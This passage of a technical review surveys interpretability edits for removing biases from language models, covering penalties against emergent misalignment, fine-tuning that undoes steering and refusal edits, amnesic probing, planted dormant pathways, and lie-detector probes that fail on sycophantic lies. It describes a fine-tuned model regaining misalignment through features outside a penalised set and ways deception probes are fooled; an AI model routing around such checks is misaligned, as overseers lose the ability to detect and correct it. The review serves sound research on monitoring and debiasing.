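A model that can't use one representation of a variable may learn another. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *BLOCK-EM*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give bad financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers to other prompts from 0% to 40%. They selected 20 autoencoder features at layer 20 that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one.

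Instead of ablating these features, Ustaomeroglu and Qu added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of squared excesses).

A feature's excess is how far it has moved beyond its value in the original model, in the direction associated with misalignment. The misalignment rate was 21% with a penalty weight of λ = 1,000 and 2.8% with λ = 100,000, but 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher value. Keeping the layers after layer 20 fixed reduced misalignment to about 3% with little loss of coherence. Penalising random features had no such benefit. Across six kinds of training data, the penalty gave a better trade-off than preventative steering or inoculation prompting.

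These results come from one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Three further experiments helped locate the cause:

- Keeping the later layers fixed didn't stop the return, so the model did not need to change those layers to get around the penalty.
- Replacing the layer-20 activations with the original model's as the model wrote each token eliminated misalignment, so the signal was already present at that layer.
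- A new search found other features at layer 20 that affected misalignment. Penalising both the old and new features kept the rate lower.

The model had apparently learned to produce the behaviour through features outside the original 20. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw a similar return of misalignment when they blocked weight changes along a direction found from labelled answers. Misalignment was 0.6% after one pass and 3.3% after two. Performance on the coding task also rose, from 78.8% to 93.6%, so the low misalignment after one pass may partly reflect less training. With GRASP, misalignment stayed at zero after two and three passes.

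A model can also retain a trait that appears only with particular prompts. Riché and colleagues found that after inoculation prompting, unwanted traits reappeared when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even one with the opposite meaning, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." In three experiments, they found no such triggers with the basic version of their adapters, but they did find some with versions that kept more of the wanted trait.

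### When later fine-tuning brings the bias back

Companies often fine-tune a model after its developers have tried to remove a bias. In *Causal-Debias*, Zhou, Mao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a version of BERT, whose representations other researchers had made less gendered, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Plots of the word representations showed that fine-tuning almost undid the earlier improvement. They therefore reduced bias during fine-tuning itself. They added copies of sentences with gendered or racial words swapped, along with similar sentences from other texts, and trained the model to rely on patterns that held across demographic groups. This reduced stereotyped associations on three tasks.

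In Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, the starting point was an edit built into the weights of five newer models. To make answers shorter, the researchers amplified a direction d associated with brevity:

W′ = W + a(ddᵀW),

where W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream and a sets the strength. The same formula with a minus sign removes a direction, completely if a = 1. The table gives the average length of answers in tokens.

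| Model | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

The effect survived reinforcement learning in every model, but supervised fine-tuning reversed most of it in Qwen and all of it in SOLAR. The two kinds of training used different data, so the comparison doesn't show which method is safer. In a second test, the researchers suppressed refusals instead. Supervised fine-tuning restored much of the refusal behaviour, although only about 0.1% of its examples contained refusals.

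Fine-tuning never reversed more than 0.79% of the edit to the weights, even where the behaviour returned completely. A bias may therefore have returned even if the edited direction is still suppressed. Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training. For a hiring model, the risk should be greatest when a company fine-tunes it on biased past decisions, because that training rewards the model for relearning the bias.

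## Checking that the right variable was removed and nothing else

If a hiring model gives the same answers for applicants with Black-sounding and White-sounding names after an edit, the edit may have removed race from the decision. Or it may have damaged the model so badly that nothing in the résumé affects the answer, or added a signal that cancels the effect of race. Researchers need several tests to distinguish these cases, because a bad edit can pass any single test.

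### The tests

| Test | What passing it shows |
|---|---|
| The output stays the same across new counterfactual pairs | The variable, as these inputs express it, no longer affects this decision |
| A newly trained probe can't read the variable from the edited activations | Predictors of that kind can't recover the variable at that place in the model |
| The same edit to a random direction or subspace of equal size has no such effect | The effect comes from the chosen direction and not from disturbing the model |
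| Supplying the variable again restores what the edit changed | The edit's effects come from losing this variable and not others |
| Other variables affect the output as before, and general ability is intact | The model still has the information it needs |
| Acceptance rates and accuracy remain reasonable | Outcomes are not equal merely because the model rejects or accepts everyone |

In the first test, if no answer changes in n pairs, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), or 3% for 100 pairs. Researchers should count changed answers instead of comparing group averages. They should also measure how often the answer changes when the model gets the same résumé twice.

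The probe test applies only to edits meant to erase the variable, not to those that block one path. If a linear probe can't recover the variable, a nonlinear method still might.

To check that an edit left other variables intact, a researcher can change an applicant's experience from two years to ten and compare the effect on the score before and after the edit. General tests such as MMLU can miss damage to these variables, because a model could answer every knowledge question correctly while ignoring experience in résumés. The experience test also catches edits like Nguyen and Tan's, which set Gemma's race subspace to zero and made the model reject every applicant.

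### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing erases a variable to find out whether a model uses it. Elazar and colleagues applied it to BERT's word predictions, using iterative nullspace projection to erase six linguistic variables. In one control, they deleted as many random directions as the projection had removed. In the other, they attached the correct label, such as "noun", to each edited activation and retrained the output layer to use it.

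Erasing a word's broad part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. BERT therefore seems to use part of speech. Erasing information about whether a word begins a phrase raised accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%, although this variable could be predicted correctly with a probe 85% of the time.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the variables and compared three erasers. Mean projection finds the directions that separate each class's mean activation from the mean of all the other classes, and deletes them in one step. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any edit.

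| Variable and eraser | Variable erased | Random directions deleted | Erased, then correct label supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role, nullspace projection | 8.7% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
| Syntactic role, mean projection | 79.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Syntactic role, LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% |
| Detailed part of speech, nullspace projection | 14.6% | 4.9% | 92.2% |
| Detailed part of speech, mean projection | 65.4% | 93.9% | 96.8% |
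| Detailed part of speech, LEACE | 71.0% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Broad part of speech, nullspace projection | 73.0% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| Broad part of speech, mean projection | 86.9% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| Broad part of speech, LEACE | 90.2% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

With nullspace projection, deleting random directions lowered accuracy more than the real edit did for two of the three variables, so the fall in accuracy isn't evidence that BERT uses those two. With mean projection and LEACE, the real edit always lowered accuracy more than random deletion did. These methods also deleted far fewer directions, 41 for syntactic role compared with 779 for nullspace projection.

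However, the random control was probably unfair to nullspace projection, because the directions that method deletes overlap, while random ones hardly do. In a version of the experiment that hid the word from BERT, deleting 738 directions for syntactic role reduced the number of independent dimensions in the data by only 425. Deleting 738 random directions would remove nearly all of BERT's 768 dimensions, leaving about 30. A fair control should remove as many independent dimensions as nullspace projection does.

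The last column is better evidence that nullspace projection removes too much. After nullspace projection, supplying the correct syntactic role brought accuracy back to only 87.1%, about 10 points less than with the other erasers. Some figures exceed 94.1% because supplying a label and retraining raises accuracy even when nothing has been erased, by 3 to 4 points according to Elazar and colleagues. The shortfall at 92.2% is therefore larger than a comparison with 94.1% suggests.

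Passing this control doesn't prove that an edit removed only its target. Elazar and colleagues note that the edit may also have removed other information whose loss the model can compensate for once it has the label. Another task might need that information.

In a similar control for hiring, researchers could replace the part of each activation that the edit removed with the average of that part across applicants of the same race. This would restore race but no other detail about the applicant. If the model then returned to its original decisions, the edit would have removed little else that affected those decisions.

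#### Turning an edited activation back into text

Another way to look for side effects is to translate the edited activations into text. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) trained a model to reconstruct short biographies from a text encoder's activations. They then edited the gender in those activations and reconstructed the biographies from the edited versions.

After LEACE erased gender from women's biographies, human readers judged 66% of the reconstructed texts to be about men, up from 11% of the originals. The share they judged to be about women fell from 85% to 26%. Erasing gender therefore did not make the texts read as neutral. This may be due more to the reconstruction than to the edit, because a model that has to produce a pronoun without any information about gender will default to its usual one.

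Other edits moved men's activations toward women's. In one example, a lawyer who had handled "a variety of different issues" became one whose work included family law. The edit may have changed the lawyer's specialty along with gender, or the change may have come from the reconstruction, which alters details even without an edit. Comparing the text with a reconstruction from the unedited activation helps to tell which.

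### The patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping part of an activation can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. Its three neurons have the activation h = (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Only the third neuron carries x to the output. The first neuron also holds x but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

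Suppose the target has x = 1 and the source has x = 5, so their activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their positions along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), a direction that leaves out the third neuron, are 1/√2 and 5/√2. Replacing the target's position with the source's adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the target's activation, making it (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if x had changed to 5, so distributed alignment search (DAS) would give v a perfect score.

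The same thing can happen when researchers remove a variable. Deleting the component along v turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x). The output is now −x + x = 0 for every input, though the third neuron still holds x and the second now cancels it in the output. If x stood for race, the edited model would treat every counterfactual pair identically, but a probe could still read race. The bias would also return if later training changed the weight on the second neuron. With a weight of 1 instead of 2, for example, the output would be x/2.

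#### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The variable was which of the two names came first. The researchers used DAS to find a direction for it in the hidden activation of one MLP, and another in the residual stream after the same layer.

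At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of the MLP's hidden activation are disconnected, because the matrix that produces the MLP's output maps them to only 768 dimensions. The researchers split the direction into a disconnected part and the rest, then swapped along the rest alone. For the residual stream, they counted a part as disconnected if the three attention heads that mainly determine the name could not read it. The table shows how much each swap reduced the gap between the model's scores for the correct and wrong names. A value above 100% means that the wrong name scored higher on average.

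| Part swapped | Hidden activation of the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. An effective direction existed even when the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, so its existence doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

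They recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything a layer adds at a token position has to pass through it. Most of the edits to hiring models and reward models were made there, so this illusion is less likely in those cases but still possible.

#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the split can reject a good direction. In the three-neuron network, the direction that carries the signal is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping along this remainder changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect.

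That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, as the formula for swapping along a direction requires, the output is 5. But the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because in a network with one output, only one direction affects that output. So the objection holds for this small network, where the split can't separate the good direction from the illusory one with either calculation. It doesn't show that the split fails in GPT-2, where the two directions gave very different results.

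Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find the variable. A large percentage fall in preference can mean little, since a drop in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 roughly halves the preference but leaves the answer the same. Makelov and colleagues reply in their paper that several components often contribute to one answer, so a single component can matter without changing the answer on its own.

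In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained directions to change one remembered fact into another, such as the city where a landmark stands, and tested each direction on the same pair of facts it was trained on. Wu and colleagues also object to this experiment, arguing that such a direction only learns to produce one answer and that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples. The experiment on names did test on new names and sentences.

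The two groups agree on the arithmetic and on much of the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the name variable, they got the expected answer in about 70% of swaps in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They reject the word "illusion" because they see a dormant pathway as a real fact about what the network can compute. However, someone removing a bias needs to know what the network normally computes, and changing the output isn't enough to show that, whatever the pathway is called.

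#### Planting hidden pathways

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests how often DAS works through a pathway that the model does not normally use, when one exists. The researchers planted pathways in pretrained language models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' behaviour did not change. On a task about gender, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps found by DAS then worked mainly through the planted pathways. DAS still succeeded when the researchers excluded the subspace that the model used.

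Liu and Chen planted the pathways, so these percentages don't measure how common the problem is in ordinary models. The results still show that nothing in a search for the largest effect on the output favors the model's normal mechanism.

One remedy is to check whether the edit produces unusual activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that a dormant direction does not vary across ordinary inputs, so any movement along it takes the activations outside their natural range. In the three-neuron network, the second neuron is always 0 until the edit changes it. Liu and Chen's detector had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 for identifying swaps that succeeded through the wrong mechanism, but only when individual neurons went outside their usual range. A pathway spread over many neurons could be harder to detect.

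### When internal and output measures disagree

A model's activations can become more similar for two groups without its decisions becoming more similar. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied six open models that recommended films, books or games based on a user's history. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in a statement of the user's gender, age or race, such as "The user is a woman".

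The researchers measured the internal shift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two activations, averaged over four layers with more weight on layers where a probe could predict the attribute well. They measured the output shift as 1 minus the overlap between the two lists of ten recommendations, with more weight on the top places. The two measures were only weakly related. Their rank correlation, averaged over the six models, ranged from 0.04 to 0.22 across the nine combinations of product and attribute.

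Lu and colleagues then removed a gender direction from the five most gender-sensitive layers of two models. The table gives the three cases they measured.

| Model and product | Internal shift, before → after | Output shift, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.007 → 0.001 | 0.400 → 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.003 → 0.002 | 0.381 → 0.588 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 → 0.0001 | 0.359 → 0.764 |

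The paper reports that the edit cut the internal shift by a factor of three to eight, although the rounded figures for books imply a smaller cut. The output shift rose every time and more than doubled in Qwen3-32B. Three other cases follow the same pattern, but their figures are estimates and add no independent evidence.

This edit would have looked successful to someone who examined only the activations. Cosine similarity treats all directions alike, so it may have hidden a tiny remaining difference that had a large effect because it lay along a direction that later layers use. The edit may also have made the recommendations less stable, so that any small change to the prompt would alter the list. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by deleting random directions and by changing an irrelevant word in the prompt instead of the user's gender.

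#### Internal differences without different decisions

Fuentes and Mueller found no significant group differences in hiring rates. They also asked three models 2,000 work-related questions, adding a detail about the user, such as "I'm a woman", and measured each activation's position along the expertise direction and the reading level of the answer.

Demographic details affected the internal expertise score more than they affected the reading level of the answers. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the score was higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, but the reading level hardly varied with race. Income affected both measures. Stating a relevant occupation generally narrowed the differences between groups. The evidence on race and gender is uncertain, though, because the caption to the paper's main figure reports no significant differences by race or gender.

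The internal differences might affect decisions in other settings, since subtracting the expertise vector lowered Llama-3-8B's hiring rate from 95% to 41%. But the model may not ordinarily rely on the expertise direction, because without steering, the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. An internal difference is therefore a reason to test more prompts, but is not by itself evidence of biased decisions.

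### Interference between features

An edit can remove the right variable and still change others, because directions for different variables are rarely at right angles. In the earlier example, the pronoun feature has the direction (1, 0), the hospital feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (2.2, 1.6) if the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly. If a later layer measures hospital work by the activation's position along (0.6, 0.8), it gets 2.6. Setting the pronoun feature to zero changes the activation to (1.2, 1.6) and lowers this measurement to 2.0, even though the hospital feature has not changed.

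Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, proved a limit on this kind of error in a simplified linear model. When a researcher changes one feature by δ, the extra error in the output is at most proportional to

δ² × (d − 1) × μ,

where d is the number of features and μ is the average squared cosine similarity between pairs of them. If all features were at right angles, μ would be zero. That is impossible when a dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions, as most sparse autoencoders do. With m dimensions, (d − 1) × μ is at least d/m − 1.

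Miller and colleagues tried to reduce the overlap. They took a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features and trained it further with a penalty on the squared inner products between features. They then inserted it in the middle of Gemma-2-2B and trained the language model around it on maths problems.

One test of the result was to swap the features that represent men's first names while the model solved maths problems. A perfect edit would change "Mike" to another name and leave the calculation alone. Across 3,960 combinations of names and problems, the new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty. Accuracy on the maths did not differ significantly.

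Measures of side effects improved less. The share of the original answer's wording that remained in the same order after the swap rose from 0.763 without the penalty to 0.773 with the strongest penalty. At two intermediate strengths, it fell below the no-penalty value, to 0.746 and 0.730. The difference between the sets of features active before and after the swap followed a similar pattern. The penalty made the intended change more reliable, but the evidence that it limited other changes is weaker.

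The test was also easy, because the name in a maths problem doesn't affect the answer. In a résumé, an unwanted variable such as gender may share directions with variables that should affect the decision, such as experience or occupation. The method requires retraining the language model, so it can't make an edit to a finished model more precise.

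## When an intervention carries over to new cases

An edit can pass every test in the previous section and still fail on new prompts, because each test covers only the inputs used in it. A company that removes race from a hiring model will use that model on job adverts and applicants that the tests did not include.

### Kinds of new case

New cases can differ from the ones used to fit an edit in at least six ways:

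- other wording, such as a résumé set out as a list instead of a paragraph
- another task, such as university admissions instead of hiring
- another signal of the same variable, such as a college instead of a name
- another bias, such as gender instead of race
- another model, including a fine-tuned version of the same one
- inputs chosen under optimisation pressure, such as answers from a model trained to score well with an edited reward model

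An intervention that works on one kind of new case may not work on another. Karvonen and Marks's hiring edit still worked when applicants' colleges, rather than their names, indicated their demographic group. That result gives no evidence about whether the edit would work on a fine-tuned version of the model, or on applicants who adapt their résumés to the edit.

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) estimated which connections between components mattered most to a bias in GPT-2 and Llama 2, and compared the lists across several of these changes. For nationality bias, adding "As expected" before "Afghan people are so" changed most of the top connections. For gender bias, the lists overlapped substantially between two sentences about a doctor, one describing a mistake and the other a miracle. Nationality and gender bias shared almost no top connections. Fine-tuning on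 Shakespeare's text also changed the list for nationality bias, but not the bias itself.

The comparison did not apply an edit from one wording to another, so the different lists do not prove that such an edit would fail. The edits were also unreliable to begin with. Disrupting the top connections for the shorter nationality prompt reduced bias by 36% in GPT-2 Small, but it also reduced the model's performance on a grammar test by 23%. In GPT-2 Large, disrupting the top connections for that prompt raised bias by 9%.

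### Something that coincided with the variable

An edit fails on new cases if the researchers fitted it to something that merely accompanied the variable. The clearest evidence comes from lie detectors, probes trained to read from a model's activations whether its answer is true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on questions where the true answer broke an instruction. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)" above "[11]". In Llama 3.3 70B, nearly all the probes did worse than chance, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39. The one exception ranked answers the wrong way round on other tests. The probes' training data had apparently linked truth with obedience, so deleting a direction found by one of these probes might make a model less obedient without changing how it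 represents truth.

A second test used 8,916 answers, half of them from models playing characters such as a flat-earther. One probe had an AUROC of 0.90 when the true answers followed an ordinary prompt and the false ones followed the character's prompt. This comparison was easy because the prompt alone was enough to tell which answers were false. When both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.33.

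To break the link in the training data, Von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the prompt told the model to answer wrongly, so that the true answer was unlikely and went against the instruction. A probe trained on the expanded data scored 0.98 on both versions of the character test. But in Gemma 4, one older probe passed all three of the researchers' tests for specific confounders and still scored only 0.17 with the character's prompt, so there are probably confounders that nobody has identified.

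The new cases in a test can also share a confounder with the training data. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, perfectly detected lies about two others. But all the lies shared a template, and the paper warns that the probes may have learned it. High accuracy does not rule this out, since *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that accurate probes often rely heavily on features that only correlate with the concept. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tries to prevent this reliance by limiting which components of the activations a probe may use. A language model could partly identify the useful components without data from the new setting.

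### Different representations in different contexts

Even with perfect data, an edit can fail in a new context because the model represents the variable differently there. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five types of true and false statement: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one type worked on the others but were close to chance (about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to match the user's. A probe trained on all the data did well everywhere. The model therefore has directions that work across contexts, but data from one context may not be enough to find them.

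When LEACE erased one type of truth at a time, probes could no longer detect the erased type, but they still detected each of the other types perfectly when trained on it. By analogy, an eraser fitted to race in hiring prompts could leave race detectable in loan applications.

The directions that worked across contexts were also less useful for steering the model's behaviour. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along context-specific directions widened the log-probability gap between correct and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the test contained only factual questions, which favours directions learned from facts.

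Ying and colleagues could predict how well a probe would transfer from the angle between its direction, w₁, and the direction of a probe trained on the new data, w₂. The ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in transfer, and a version weighted by the covariance matrix Σ of the new activations explained 98%:

similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂).

Suppose the two probes are w₁ = (1, 3) and w₂ = (1, −3), and the activations have variance 100 in the first entry and 1 in the second, with no covariance. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, but the weighted cosine is 91/109, or about 0.83, because the probes disagree only on the second entry, which varies much less than the first. Training the second probe requires labels from the new context, so this measure can help explain a failure after the fact but can't be used to predict one in a context without labels.

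#### Strong effects that depend on the format

Choosing the part of the model with the largest effect on the output can make transfer worse. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave four models examples of a relation, such as pairs of opposites. The examples appeared in English, in another language, and as multiple-choice questions. The researchers selected one set of attention heads by their causal effect on the output and another by whether the heads' outputs stayed similar across formats. The top five heads in the two sets never overlapped.

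They then summed each set's outputs into a vector and used it to steer a model toward the opposite of "salty". The table shows which token's probability rose most in Llama 3.1 70B, and by how many percentage points.

| Format of the examples behind the vector | Heads with the largest causal effect | Heads most stable across formats |
|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French | start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
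| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The attention heads with the largest causal effect on the output encoded both the relation and the format. Although these relations are not unwanted variables, researchers choose many edits the same way, by their effect on the output for one kind of prompt.

### Compensation by other components

After a component is ablated, others sometimes compensate for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer, another could compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads, although it was incomplete and noisy.

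A newer explanation is that removing a component also stops other components from opposing it, and nothing new switches on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied four models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, a core of one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Some later components opposed the core even in the unedited model. Suppose the core adds 10 to the score for the right verdict, and a component that responds to the core subtracts 3. Removing the core also removes the −3, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10, as if something had repaired 3 points of damage.

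To test this, the researchers varied the core's signal gradually. If an edit gives a neuron the value v, its dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint of the neuron's values on a true statement and its false partner, and Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's own. A dose of 1 is the normal activation, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 swaps their values. Between 1 and −1, a later component's contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line, E = own + γλ. A component that switched on only after damage would instead have stayed flat and then risen. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core. How closely a component's weights aligned with the core predicted the size of its slope fairly well (rank correlation 0.73), so researchers could list likely compensators before an ablation.

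The formula also shows why the same ablation can act differently on new prompts. In the earlier example, race had the values 3 and 1. Setting it to zero gives the first applicant a dose of −2 and the second a dose of +2, both far outside the normal range. If another prompt format gave the values 1 and −1, setting race to zero would give both applicants a dose of 0, which is the neutral point.

An effect can also survive for reasons other than compensation. Even when Ahmad and colleagues gave the core its value from the opposite statement, 43% to 47% of the total effect remained, because information about the statement also reached the verdict by other routes. They did not study demographic variables, so it is unknown whether race has similar counterweights.

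### Information carried by proxies

An edit can remove race itself but leave details that reveal it, and the strength of these proxies varies between groups of applicants. He et al. show that the covariance between activations and a variable such as race has two parts, one found among equally qualified people and one that comes from the link between race and qualification. An eraser that removes both parts therefore depends on how strong that link is in the data used to fit it.

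In the earlier example, 80% of group A and 20% of group B were qualified, and an eraser equalised the average scores by lowering A's by 0.3 and raising B's by 0.3. In a new pool where half of each group is qualified, the averages would be equal without the edit, but the same edit makes them 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B.

Later layers can also recover a removed variable by combining the edited activation with information from elsewhere. Suppose group and qualification are unrelated, each takes the values 0 and 1 equally often, and the edited activation is 1 exactly when they differ. The activation alone contains no information about group, but a later layer that also receives the qualification from another token can compute the group exactly. Simai and colleagues therefore warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness.

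### CARE

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, address both confounders and differences in representation. Their method, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), uses examples labelled with the variable and with a context, such as the style of the prompt. It gives each activation h from context z the score

c = w₀·h + w_z·h + b,

where w₀ is a direction shared by all contexts, w_z is a correction for context z at right angles to w₀, and both have length 1. Training fits them together so that c predicts the variable, with an optional term that keeps each correction informative on its own. Another optional penalty discourages the shared direction from working much better in some contexts than in others. In an unfamiliar context, one uses w₀ alone.

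The tests covered grammatical number, harmful requests and toxic text in four models. In the training data for grammatical number, 95% of singular subjects were in simple sentences and 95% of plural ones were in sentences with a relative clause. The hardest test reversed these proportions. In GPT-2, accuracy then fell from 93% to 6% for the difference in means and from 93% to 19% for an ordinary probe, but only from 99% to 85% for CARE's shared direction. For harmful requests in Gemma-2B, the shared direction was 82% accurate on the reversed data, compared with 47% for an ordinary probe. In layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, it was only 45% accurate, though this was still better than the other methods.

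CARE was significantly more accurate than the alternatives in 28 of 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test data. It also transferred to contexts absent from training. The shared direction was the most accurate in 11 of 15 tests on toxic statements about five new demographic groups. It reached 80% accuracy in Gemma-2B on a new dataset of harmful and harmless requests, compared with 67% for the best alternative.

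The advantage was smaller for interventions. CARE changed the model's behaviour most in 19 of the 30 combinations, and the simple difference in means did so in the other 11, including all six toxicity tests in GPT-2. Interventions scored higher if they made the opposite behaviour more likely. Removing a variable should instead make behaviour independent of it, so these results do not show how well CARE would work for removal. CARE also needs context labels, so someone must first guess which contexts matter.

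### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues argue that many interpretability findings fail to generalise because researchers claim more than their evidence supports. They distinguish three levels of claim, which apply to a hiring model as follows:

1. Association. A successful probe shows only that race is readable, and only on inputs like those tested.
2. Intervention. If fixing part of the activations narrows the racial gap, this shows that the edit has that average effect on the tested prompts. It does not show that the model has no other route from race to the decision, or that the edit works on other prompts.
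3. Counterfactual. The claim that a particular rejected applicant would have been accepted if race had had no effect also requires knowing what to hold fixed. One can rerun the model on the same résumé with an edit, but the result answers this question only if the edit changes race and nothing else.

Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next, and even evidence at the right level may fit several explanations. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence and stated assumptions leave only one answer. Suppose every Black applicant in the data attended one college and every White applicant another. A direction for race and a direction for college fit these data equally well. They give different results only for applicants who break this pattern, such as a Black applicant from the other college. More data of the same kind would not distinguish them. Researchers need examples in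 which race and college vary separately, or an assumption that rules out one of the explanations.

In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That estimate depends partly on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which authors may use loosely.

Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task supports a wider claim only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the test but fail in use. They make this argument in reply to the objection that a method needs only to work on well-chosen test tasks, and in practice it means choosing harder ones. Their framework does not yet predict which new prompts an edit will cover. They point to transportability, the theory of when causal effects carry over from one population to another, but list its use for such predictions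 as an open question.

### Predicting behaviour from a causal mechanism

If researchers know which internal variable a model uses to get answers right, they may be able to tell when it will go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B, with five tasks and two changes to the inputs of each. Their best method works as follows:

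1. Use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the subspace for a variable that the model uses on familiar inputs.
2. Run the model on a new input and copy that subspace into its activations on several familiar inputs that it answers correctly.
3. Check how often the output changes as the causal model predicts. The more often it does, the more likely the answer to the new input is to be correct.

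In one task, the model had to name the person mentioned only once in a sentence. When the names changed to another language, this method predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of almost 1.00, compared with 0.77 for the model's confidence and 0.61 for a probe on the last token. It was the best method in eight of the ten tests. But in a task about refusing questions on Harry Potter, the model's confidence did better when the prompts were longer (0.93 compared with 0.86). Some subspaces in early layers passed the swap test but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes those variables whether or not its final answer is right.

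These results concern whether an answer is correct, not whether an edit still works. But the same check could be useful before applying an edit to a new kind of prompt, and it doesn't require knowing the right decisions. If copying the race subspace from the new prompts doesn't change decisions as expected, race may be affecting them through a part of the model outside that subspace.

### The experiments compared

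The table covers edits, steering and probes. A probe that transfers shows only that the variable is still readable along the same direction.

| Experiment | What changed between fitting and testing | Did the effect hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tan, race | Paragraph to list | No, the model rejected nearly everyone |
| Karvonen and Marks, race and gender | Invented scenarios to real résumés | Yes, but acceptance rates shifted |
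| Opiełka and colleagues, word relations | Language or question format | Weakly for the strongest heads, better for stable ones |
| Nguyen and Tan, race | Admissions to hiring | Unclear, little better than a random edit |
| Ying and colleagues, truth (probe) | Ordinary statements to sycophantic lies | No |
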